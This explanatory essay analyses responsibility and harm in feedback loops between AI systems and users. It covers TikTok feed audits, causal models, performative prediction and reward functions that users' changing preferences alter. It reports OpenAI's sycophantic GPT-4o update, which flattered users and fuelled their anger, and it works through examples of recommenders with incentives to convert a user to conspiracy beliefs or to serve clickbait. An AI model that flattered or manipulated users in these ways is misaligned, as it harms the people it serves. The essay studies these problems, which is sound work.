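# Responsibility and harm when AI systems and their users change each other

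## Feedback loops, causal models and kinds of responsibility

In a feedback loop between an AI system and its users, the system's actions change the people or conditions that its later actions respond to. Such loops arise in recommender systems, which choose content for each user based on past behaviour, in automated trading, and in long conversations with chatbots. They pose a problem for ethics and law because courts and philosophers usually decide who brought about an outcome, and whether it harmed anyone, by tracing causes in one direction, from an act to its effects. In a loop, the effects also help to cause the next act.

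On the short-video service TikTok, for example, a recommender picks the videos in each user's For You feed, the app's opening screen. According to TikTok (2023), the recommender draws on likes, shares, comments and follows, and gives more weight to strong signs of interest, such as watching a longer video to the end. The company advises anyone who wants to shape the feed to simply use the app. Watching a video therefore influences what comes next, whether or not the viewer intends it to.

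In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts on simulated phones to measure how strongly the feed reacts. One account searched for cooking videos, watched 25 of them, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Of those 200 videos, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the counts were 89 and 3. The feed also showed fewer cooking videos when accounts stopped watching them. In a follow-up test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that began to skip them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) used bots that also liked videos and followed their creators.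 Gaming videos rose to 67.4% of what the gaming bots saw, and the increase mostly began within the first 200 videos.

Both audits cover only half of the loop. A bot follows a fixed script and has no tastes for a feed to alter, so the experiments show that behaviour changes the feed but not whether the feed changes the person. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate both halves. At each step the recommender picks a video based on past engagement and viewing time, the video shifts the simulated user's opinion, and the new opinion governs how the user engages with the next video. Davidson and Ye assume the shift in opinion, so their simulation is not evidence that real feeds cause one. If the assumption holds for a real viewer, what she watches this week is an effect of last week's feed and a cause of next week's. She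 can say that the feed made her a keen cook, the platform can reply that she kept watching, and both statements may be true.

### How the loops run

An AI system's output can affect its later input in two ways. In the fast loop, each action or message influences the next while the system is in use. In the slow loop, developers retrain the system on data it helped to produce.

In a recommender, the fast loop can work in two ways, which Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. A recommendation may change the person's interests. Or it may change only the record from which the system estimates those interests, because viewing time depends on what the feed offered even if the viewer's tastes stay the same. In their simulation of a platform with a single relevant video, the first mechanism made interested users more interested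 and uninterested users less so. The second left interest unchanged and gradually corrected an estimate that had started too low for one group. Either mechanism could explain a feed that fills up with cooking. The distinction matters for judgments of harm because a preference shift (a change in what the user wants or values) differs from an improvement in the system's estimate of the user's interests.

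Pagan and colleagues treat retraining as a further type of loop, because recommendations determine which data the next version of the model will learn from. This slow loop can still run in minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok, which trains continuously on incoming user actions and sends updated parameters to the live system at intervals of minutes. The company that retrains a model can also change. In January 2026 a group of investors set up a joint venture for TikTok in the United States. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture will retrain the recommendation algorithm on US user data, while ByteDance keeps a 19.9% stake. When a loop passes from one operator to another, it is harder to say whose conduct produced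 a given feed.

A trading agent is a program that places orders in a market in response to prices. Suppose its rule is to buy when the price rises. Its purchase nudges the price up, the higher price triggers the rule again, and the agent buys more. If the rule is instead to sell when the price rises, the agent's sales dampen the rise. The fast loop runs through a price that all traders share, so the effects of one agent's orders mix with those of everyone else's. The slow loop appears when a firm refits its trading rule to price records that contain the effects of its earlier trades.

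With a chatbot, the fast loop runs from message to message. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of people with delusional beliefs and distinguished four paths: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each party's earlier messages to that party's later ones. They also warn that if earlier chatbot messages help to predict later user messages, this is evidence of influence but not proof, because some unrecorded factor may drive both. The same warning applies to every loop.

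The chatbot's slow loop became public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the update added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, but OpenAI had made several changes at once and did not measure the effect of this one separately. Each person who pressed thumbs-up had very slightly changed the answers that strangers later received. A slow loop can also form without ratings, because text written by language models ends up in the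 training data of later models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that a relatively small amount of real data is enough to stabilise this process.

### Structural causal models and the but-for test

Some causal claims are general, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer. Others concern an actual cause, an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Questions of responsibility mostly concern actual causes. The leading idea about actual causes comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him as saying that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. A statement about what would have happened is called a counterfactual.

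Structural causal models turn counterfactuals into calculations. Such a model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value as a function of its direct causes. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, a survey of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, starts from a very small example. Suzy throws a rock at a window and the window breaks. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, and let WB be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it stays whole. The model is:

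ST = 1
WB = ST

The equals sign has a direction: the right-hand side determines the left. In the model as it stands, Suzy throws and the window breaks.

An intervention shows what would have happened otherwise by replacing a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations alone. Replacing the first line with ST = 0 gives WB = 0, so the window would not have broken without the throw. Replacing the second line with WB = 0, as if someone had boarded up the window in time, leaves ST at 1, because an intervention can change only the variable it sets and the variables that depend on it.

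This yields the but-for test, which the common law has long used. X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if two conditions hold:

1. X = x and Y = y are the actual values.
2. There is some other value x′ such that, after an intervention setting X to x′, Y is no longer y.

Suzy's throw passes the but-for test. The window's breaking correctly fails as a cause of her throw, because changing the window in the model does not change whether she threw. The test has a well-known weakness with backup causes. If Billy is ready to throw in case Suzy does not, the window breaks either way, so her throw is not a but-for cause even though her rock broke the window. Much of the work on formal definitions of actual cause tries to fix this. The same problem arises for feeds, since a rival app might have supplied the same videos.

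### Why acyclicity matters

Hitchcock's survey covers only acyclic models, whose equations can be ordered so that each variable appears on the left of an equation before it appears on the right of another. This restriction is standard in this literature and has two benefits.

An acyclic causal model has exactly one solution, which can be found by starting from the values that come from outside and computing each variable in turn. In *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) rightly call this trivial, but the but-for test relies on it, because the test requires a single value that Y would have had. An acyclic model also gives an order in which to trace causes. Someone who starts at the outcome and moves upstream will never arrive back at the outcome, and if X is a but-for cause of Y, then Y is not a but-for cause of X.

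A cyclic model, in which some variable is indirectly one of its own causes, may have no solution or more than one. The equations x = y and y = x have infinitely many solutions, while x = y and y = x + 1 have none. Bongers and colleagues point out that even a cyclic model that starts with a unique solution may not have one after an intervention. The but-for test consists of an intervention followed by a comparison, so in such a model the outcome could be absent in one solution and present in another, and the equations would not determine which solution to use.

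One natural reply is that real influence takes time. Monday's feed affects Tuesday's taste, which affects Wednesday's feed, so giving every variable a date turns the loop into a chain. This move, called unrolling, restores the order of causes and makes the calculation possible again. But it also replaces two variables with hundreds, and each of the user's choices depends on an earlier feed, which depends on still earlier choices. It remains unclear how much of the whole development to attribute to each side.

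### Causal responsibility, blame and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things, and a loop affects each of them differently.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's action brought about an outcome, with no judgment of praise or blame. Assessing it requires a causal model and a baseline, which is an alternative course of events to compare with the actual one. For a video feed, the baseline might be no app, the same app without personalisation, or a different design. The platform's causal responsibility may be large against one of these baselines and small against another. Software can be causally responsible in this sense, as a falling branch can.

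Blame is a moral judgment on an agent for an outcome, and it also depends on what the agent knew or should have known, what it could have done instead, and what it intended. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, illustrates the role of knowledge with a firing squad. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and no marksman knows which is which. Only the marksman with live bullets caused the death, so his degree of responsibility is 1 and that of the other nine is 0. Chockler and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect, given the agent's own uncertainty. For each marksman, that is 1/10 · 1 + 9/10 · 0 = 1/10. The definition leaves out control and intention, so it covers only part of what people ordinarily mean by blame.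 It also takes the agent's uncertainty as given, even if the agent could have reduced it. For example, many people would blame a platform for never checking whether its feed changes tastes when it could have found out.

Legal liability is an obligation the law places on someone, most often to pay. It requires a legal rule that covers the case and usually a causal link of a type the rule recognises. It can fall on a person who neither caused the damage nor deserves blame for it. In Hitchcock's example, people hold Suzy morally responsible for the window but send the bill to her parents because she is a minor.

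The sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how far the three kinds of responsibility can diverge in a feedback loop. Users who rated flattering answers highly probably helped cause the sycophancy, but it would be odd to blame them, as they had no reason to foresee how their ratings would change the model. OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly" and did not try to shift responsibility onto users. The company thereby accepted a general duty of care, but its statement does not settle what it might owe in court to a user harmed by the flattery.

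### A user and a feed in two equations

A small numerical model makes these questions precise. Let p be the strength of a user's preference for one type of content, and r the share of that content in the user's feed. Both use arbitrary scales, so r = 1 does not mean that the whole feed is that type of content.

p = u + a·r
r = v + b·p

with u = 1, v = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.8.

Here u is the user's own interest, the preference they would have if the feed contained none of this content. The fixed boost v is the amount the platform promotes the content regardless of what the user does. The coefficient a measures how much exposure raises preference, half a unit for each unit of r, and b measures how closely the feed follows preference. The model is crude because it leaves out time, treats all effects as linear, and has the feed respond to the preference itself, whereas a real recommender has data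 only on clicks and viewing times.

If either coefficient is zero, the model is acyclic. Setting a = 0 describes the bots in the TikTok audits, whose "preference" stays fixed while the feed adapts to it. Setting b = 0 describes an unpersonalised feed that may still influence its audience, as a television schedule might. In both cases, one variable can be computed before the other. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, neither p nor r can be computed first, because each depends on the other. Solving the two equations together takes a line of algebra, but interpreting the solution and working out how an intervention changes it require a theory of causal models that allow cycles.

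The four numbers also come from different sources. The platform chose v and b, and the user brought u. Nobody chose a, which describes how this person reacts to exposure, although the platform may be able to estimate it. The preference p depends on all four. Because r depends on p, the term a·r already includes the user's own interest, so it does not measure the feed's contribution alone.

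## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is prediction by a model whose use changes the data it is meant to predict. A recommender that predicts a viewer will like a video shows it prominently, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it and helps make the prediction true. A navigation app that forecasts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it, which helps make the forecast false. In both cases, developers who retrain the model on the resulting data are running the slow loop.

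Economists worried about such predictions long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast would alter the activity it described (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = ŷ somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes. There may be several such forecasts, and the outcomes they cause need not be good.

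### From deployment to retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. One of their examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The loop has four steps:

1. The developer trains a model with parameters θ and deploys it.
2. People react, and new data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use.
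3. The developer trains a new model on data from D(θ).
4. The developer deploys the new model, and the data shift again.

In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the model's parameters to θ.

Developers judge a model by its loss, a score for how badly it does on given data. In ordinary machine learning, they look for the model with the lowest average loss on data that don't change. Performative risk, written PR(θ), is the model's average loss on D(θ), the data that its deployment produces.

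This leads to two ideas of a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the current model produces, so retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data that model would itself produce.

### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Their equations can also describe a video platform. Let X be 1 for viewers who have watched cooking videos before and −1 for everyone else. The model predicts that a viewer will watch a new cooking video with probability 0.5 + θX. The platform promotes the video more strongly to viewers with higher predictions, so the true probability is

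0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX

The term 0.2X represents earlier interest. In the last term, 0.2 is the sensitivity ε, which is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The loss is the squared error.

Suppose the platform starts with θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everyone and favours nobody. Cooking fans then watch the video 70% of the time. Training on these data gives θ = 0.2 and a prediction of 70%, but once the platform deploys this model, the extra promotion raises the true figure to 74%. Repeated retraining gives θ = 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable value of 0.25.

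The optimal model is θ = 1/3, which minimizes the performative risk PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

| Model | θ | Predicted for cooking fans | Actual for cooking fans | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| First retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates how often fans will watch and understates how often other viewers will, yet its squared error is lower than the stable model's. Its exaggerated predictions make fans watch more and others watch less, and this more one-sided behaviour is easier to predict.

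### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if three numbers stand in the right relation:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε·d.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change a little.
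- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, like the sides of a bowl. A larger γ pins down the best model more firmly.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, each round cuts the distance to a fifth. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge.

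A second result limits the distance between the stable and optimal models to 2Lε/γ, where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the data. So if people hardly react to the model, a developer who keeps retraining it will end up close to the optimum.

When sensitivity is too high, repeated retraining can make forecasts keep growing instead of settling. Suppose a model forecasts that a person will watch θ hours, and the person then watches 1 + εθ hours. With squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold for the sensitivity ε is 1. At ε = 0.5, retraining from a forecast of 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75 hours and approaches 2. At ε = 1.5, it gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125 hours and keeps growing until something outside the model, such as the length of the day, stops it. The equation θ = 1 + 1.5θ has a solution, θ = −2, but retraining moves away from it, and a person can't watch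 a negative number of hours.

Retraining can also make a model's forecasts oscillate. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam at one half or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the app forecasts a chance of 1, the road stays clear, so the retrained model forecasts 0. The road then jams, and the next model forecasts 1 again. Perdomo and colleagues use the same equations, without the driving example, to show that a stable model does not always exist.

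The researchers also simulated a lender that keeps retraining a credit-scoring model while applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly to changes in the model, and diverged when they reacted strongly. The financial records were real, but the researchers chose the rule for how applicants reacted, so the simulation tests the theorem and not how borrowers behave.

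It is unclear how well the theorem describes a working feed. Many recommenders are neural networks, whose loss does not curve upwards everywhere as the theorem requires. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe later versions of the theorem with conditions that neural networks can meet more easily. They know of no study that has mapped D(θ) by deploying a series of models on real people and recording how the data changed. Such a study would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. So for most real systems, nobody outside the company can say whether sensitivity is above or below the threshold.

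### Why accuracy is no evidence of innocence

At the stable point in the video example, the model predicts that 75% of cooking fans will watch, and 75% do, so an auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will find nothing wrong. But only 70% watched under the neutral model, so the prediction itself raised the share by five percentage points. Among viewers with no history of watching cooking, the share fell from 30% to 25%, as the model also predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. A feed that had shaped what people watch could predict their viewing just as well as one that hadn't, so a platform that defends its feed by citing accurate predictions has not shown that the feed left viewing unchanged.

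If the model always gives the same prediction to viewers with the same history, collecting more of the same data usually does not help separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the history. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe some exceptions. The most useful is a system that deliberately adds some randomness to its predictions. Comparing viewers who had the same history but received different predictions then shows the effect of the prediction.

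Poor accuracy does not show that a model did harm. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then offer them extra help. If the help works, more of these students graduate and the predictions turn out wrong.

The framework also lacks a baseline in which no model is deployed. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models only with one another, so their framework cannot define the effect of deployment itself. In the video example, the neutral model can stand in for this baseline only because it promotes the video equally to everyone. The missing baseline matters because retraining a stable model changes almost nothing. Comparing behaviour before and after retraining would therefore show almost no effect, even if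 the original launch had changed a great deal.

### Learning and steering

A company can improve its predictions by learning more about people as they are, or by steering them towards behaviour that suits the model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two with an identity. Let φ be the current model, θ a possible replacement, and Risk(θ, D(φ)) the average loss of θ on data produced under φ. Then

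PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they are now. The bracketed part measures steering, or how much the loss changes because the new model changes the data.

If the video platform switches from the stable model to the optimal one, the error on the current data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so the new model fits the existing audience worse. The total error still falls to 0.1833, entirely because the new model changes what viewers do. The bracketed term, −0.0111, measures the effect of that change on the error.

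Steering can happen without anyone planning it. Training on past data targets only the first term, but many companies choose between versions of a product with A/B tests, showing different versions to random groups of users and keeping the one that scores best. These tests measure the total, so a company can choose a version that steers people even if nobody there has looked at the two terms separately. Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing among the ways to optimise the total. They also note that the same distinction applies to goals other than accuracy, which would include viewing time.

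### Performative power and how to measure it

How much a company can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this performative power and define it as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of people the company deals with, and the sum runs over every person u in it. F is the set of actions the company could take, such as using different ranking rules. z(u) describes what person u does now, and z_f(u) describes what they would do if the company took action f. The function dist measures the difference between z(u) and z_f(u), and E averages over chance. The formula gives the average change across people for each action, and "sup" takes the largest average. For example, if z is the time a viewer spends on radical videos, P measures how far the platform could shift that time by changing its recommendations.

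The choice of F, the list of possible actions, matters a great deal because adding actions can raise P but never lower it. P describes what a company could do, not what it has done. Investigators do not need to find the most powerful action, because the measured effect of any action in F is a lower bound on P.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a company with little performative power gains little from steering users. Training on existing data brings its performative risk to within 4LP of the best it could achieve, where P is its performative power and L bounds how sharply its loss changes with the data. In a simple market model, they found that the ability to personalise decisions increases power, while good alternatives for users reduce it. Two competitors offering identical services can each end up with none. This assumes that users always pick the better offer, which people with years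 of history on one app may not do. They also show that as the number of companies grows, the market can approach a performatively stable point. The companies may then still shape behaviour together, even if each has little influence alone.

Investigators can sometimes measure power on a real platform without intervening. Hardt and colleagues show how existing estimates of how an item's position affects clicks or viewing can serve as lower bounds on P. Investigators can also run their own experiment, and a European competition case prompted one. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion because Google had pushed rival price-comparison services down its search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. To find out how much such changes matter, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024),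 in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension called Powermeter that rearranges search results before the user sees them. For each new search, it picked an arrangement at random. It could leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the ads and shopping boxes, or combine these changes. The rearrangement took about 40 milliseconds, and users in an early test round gave no sign of noticing it.

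Between September 2023 and January 2024 the researchers recorded 56,971 clicks from 85 participants, almost all of them on Google. When the top result kept its place, it received 43% of clicks. When it swapped places with the second result, its share fell to 24%. Moving it to third place instead lowered its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power for this outcome is at least 0.27. The effect was larger on the few searches that brought up a shopping box, where moving the top result down one place and adding ads and boxes cut its clicks by 66% compared with a page where it came first without them.

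Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that whichever result came first received the most clicks, in every arrangement they tried. All of these rankings were therefore close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked pages by clicks would have kept the same result in first place each time. Google's order contained some information about relevance, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there. But click data from a single ranking would not have shown how many of the clicks were due to relevance and how many to position.

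The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for all users. However, the Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom, which makes the result more credible. A more important limit is that the study covers only how people react to what the system shows them, which is the half of the loop that the TikTok audits leave out. The analysis also assumes that a rearranged page does not affect the same person's later searches, so it measures influence over single clicks and cannot detect a lasting change in habits or preferences.

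### When people respond slowly

The basic theory assumes that people have finished reacting by the time the developer collects new data, and that they respond to each model as if it were the first. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out how much the speed of these reactions varies. Traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a new credit model rewards.

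The survey describes an extension in which the new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the current model. In the simplest version, a fraction λ of the population stays as it was in each period and the rest responds fully:

new distribution = λ · (old distribution) + (1 − λ) · D(θ)

If λ = 0.8, 20% of the eventual change has appeared after one period and about 89% after ten. An experiment that lasts one period would underestimate the full effect by a factor of five. A company could run such a test honestly and wrongly conclude that the long-run effect is small.

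In this setting, a stable point is a pair consisting of a model and a distribution. The distribution no longer changes while the model is in use, and the model is the best choice for that distribution. Retraining still converges to such a pair under conditions like those of the original theorem, plus a limit on how strongly the new distribution can depend on the old one. The upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models grows to 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)).

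In another version, some groups react to the current model while others are still reacting to earlier ones. The data then mix the effects of several models, including some the company has already withdrawn. If TikTok's viewers respond this way, the new US venture's retraining data will for a time reflect habits formed under ByteDance.

### What the framework leaves out

Performative prediction was designed to help a developer choose a model, and it treats people's reactions as a fixed feature of the environment. D(θ) varies only with the model, so every change in the data is attributed to the model, even if something else might have caused it. In the two-equation example of a user and a feed, this means calculating what happens when the platform changes v or b while u and a stay the same. The result is useful to the platform, but it does not show how much of the outcome to attribute to the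 user.

The theory also describes whole populations rather than individuals. Suppose a new feed makes a thousand people keener on sports betting and a thousand similar people less keen, so that the two groups trade places. D(θ) stays the same, and performative risk does not reflect the change. Performative power does, because it compares what each person does with what that person would otherwise have done. But it averages the sizes of these differences and ignores their direction, so an extra hour of betting videos counts the same as an hour less. An average also cannot show which individual outcomes a change caused. In the Powermeter results, the top result lost about 19 clicks per 100 searches when it was moved down one place, but the results cannot show which searches those were.

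Neither measure shows whether a change was bad for anyone. Performative risk measures the developer's loss, and a model can predict people very well while making their lives worse. A review of the field, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), therefore proposes a matrix that rates a model by the strength of its influence and the severity of its effects, to help organisations decide how closely to govern it. Someone still has to judge severity on other grounds, and a rating for a whole system does not show that it harmed a particular user.

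The theory is even less able to express fault. A judgment of fault needs a list of what the company could have done, which the set F provides. But the framework doesn't represent what the company knew about the effects of each option, or which option it should have chosen.

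## Recommenders that change their users' preferences

A recommender rewarded whenever someone watches a video can gain by learning viewers' tastes, but also by shifting those tastes towards videos that are easier to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are worth more to a platform than others. The platform may have more content for one interest than for another, and people with a strong interest may engage more than people with a mild one. Suppose a viewer likes cooking and chess equally, but the platform has thousands of good cooking videos and only a few about chess. If a month of cooking videos would make cooking her main interest, a system rewarded for a whole year of her viewing gains by showing them, even on evenings when she would rather watch chess.

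A system rewarded only for the next click is not rewarded for such a plan. Recommenders traditionally worked this way, but YouTube, Meta and other companies have since worked on ones that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps.

Three claims about these systems are easy to confuse: that there is an incentive to change users, that a deployed system acts on it, and that users' preferences change, not just their clicks. An incentive may exist even if training never leads the system to act on it, and a feed can change people's preferences by accident, without any incentive to do so.

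### Rewards that change with the user

Engineers usually describe a problem with many steps as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, so the process cannot represent a user whose preferences change.

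Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, remove this restriction. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
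- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

T represents the system's influence on the user, because an action can change θ as well as s. The same person may score the same step differently in two cognitive states, and R represents that disagreement.

A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects her evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, so θ can change without her preferences changing. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast, but few people would say her preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues define a reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about a person at a given moment, and accept that such methods mix preferences with moods and mistakes.

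A programmer could make θ part of the state and return to an ordinary Markov decision process. But someone would still have to decide which version of the person scores each step. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning settle this without anyone raising the question. They record clicks as they happen, so each step gets the score of the person as she is at that moment. The system then maximises the expected value of

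U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , summed over H steps

where H is the planning horizon, the number of steps whose rewards the system adds up. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. It looks fair to the user, since nobody overrules what she wants at the time. However, each θ after the first depends on the system's earlier actions, so the system can raise the total by changing the person who gives the scores.

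### Bob and the conspiracy content

The main example in the 2024 paper is a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original outlook. His scores depend on his outlook at the time:

| Bob's outlook | Show conspiracy content | Leave him alone |
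|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

If Bob starts with his original outlook, the totals for the two consistent policies are:

| Planning horizon | Always leave him alone | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

At any horizon of three or more steps, the policy with the highest real-time reward converts Bob at once and keeps him converted. Converting him loses 100 in reward at the first step and gains 100 at every later step. This can happen without anyone designing the system to favour conspiracy theories. Whether the converted Bob's approval should count in the system's favour is a separate moral question.

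The numbers may be arbitrary, and −100 may be too mild if Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. If the first step scored −1,000 instead, influencing him would still give the higher total score from the thirteenth step on, and a short-video app can make thirteen recommendations in a few minutes. Carroll and colleagues also consider letting the original Bob set his score as low as it takes to prevent the change. The converted Bob could then raise his own score until influence gave the higher total again, and the two would keep adjusting their scores in response to each other forever.

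They prove a more general result for problems in which the person has two possible reward functions and the system can cause a permanent switch from one to the other. If the long-run average reward per step after the switch is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward creates an incentive to cause the switch once the horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward the system loses by causing the switch, because the loss occurs only once.

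### Influence compared with doing nothing

A claim that a system influenced someone needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a "do nothing" policy, written π_noop, which takes an empty action at every step. They build three definitions on it:

- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, … that results from π_noop.
- A policy π influences the reward function if it produces a different distribution over these sequences, that is, if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop).
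- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the reward function.

Bob keeps his original outlook in his natural evolution. Every optimal policy converts him when the horizon is three or more, so real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at those horizons, but not at a horizon of one or two.

The definitions also cover welcome influence and side effects. A good tutor changes what a pupil enjoys, and a system rewarded for good tutoring has an incentive to do the same. If a system's only objective is to act as randomly as possible, and random content happens to change people, then every optimal policy changes them. The system therefore has an incentive under the definitions, even though the change doesn't increase its reward. Earlier definitions roughly required that control over the person's reward function could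 alter the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader test because accidental influence can also be harmful. An incentive in their sense is therefore not evidence that any person or system aimed at the change.

The weak point is the empty action, because it is unclear what it would mean for a feed to do nothing. A chatbot can stay silent, but a feed could show a blank screen, posts in order of time, or random posts, and each of these might leave the user with different preferences. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default content and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. They advise more caution about influence in settings where doing nothing is especially hard to define.

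### Short and long planning horizons

If a system changes a user by giving up reward now to gain more later, an obvious remedy is to shorten the training horizon so that the later gain never makes up for the early loss. A system cannot learn to exert an influence that takes twenty steps if training covers only the next ten. Even when the influence fits within the horizon, too few steps may remain to make up for the lost reward, as in Bob's case with two steps.

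But a short horizon can also leave out the later losses that influence causes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more engagement now than a plain one, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and she engages less with whatever comes next. A system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it, because it doesn't count the later losses. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show real news at every step except the last, and then clickbait, because there is no later reward to lose. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

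So no choice of horizon removes every incentive for influence. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight objectives, including real-time reward, for systems whose users can change. Each objective either encouraged some undesirable influence or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only policy it allowed.

### Incentives that training can hide

A trained system may or may not act on an incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

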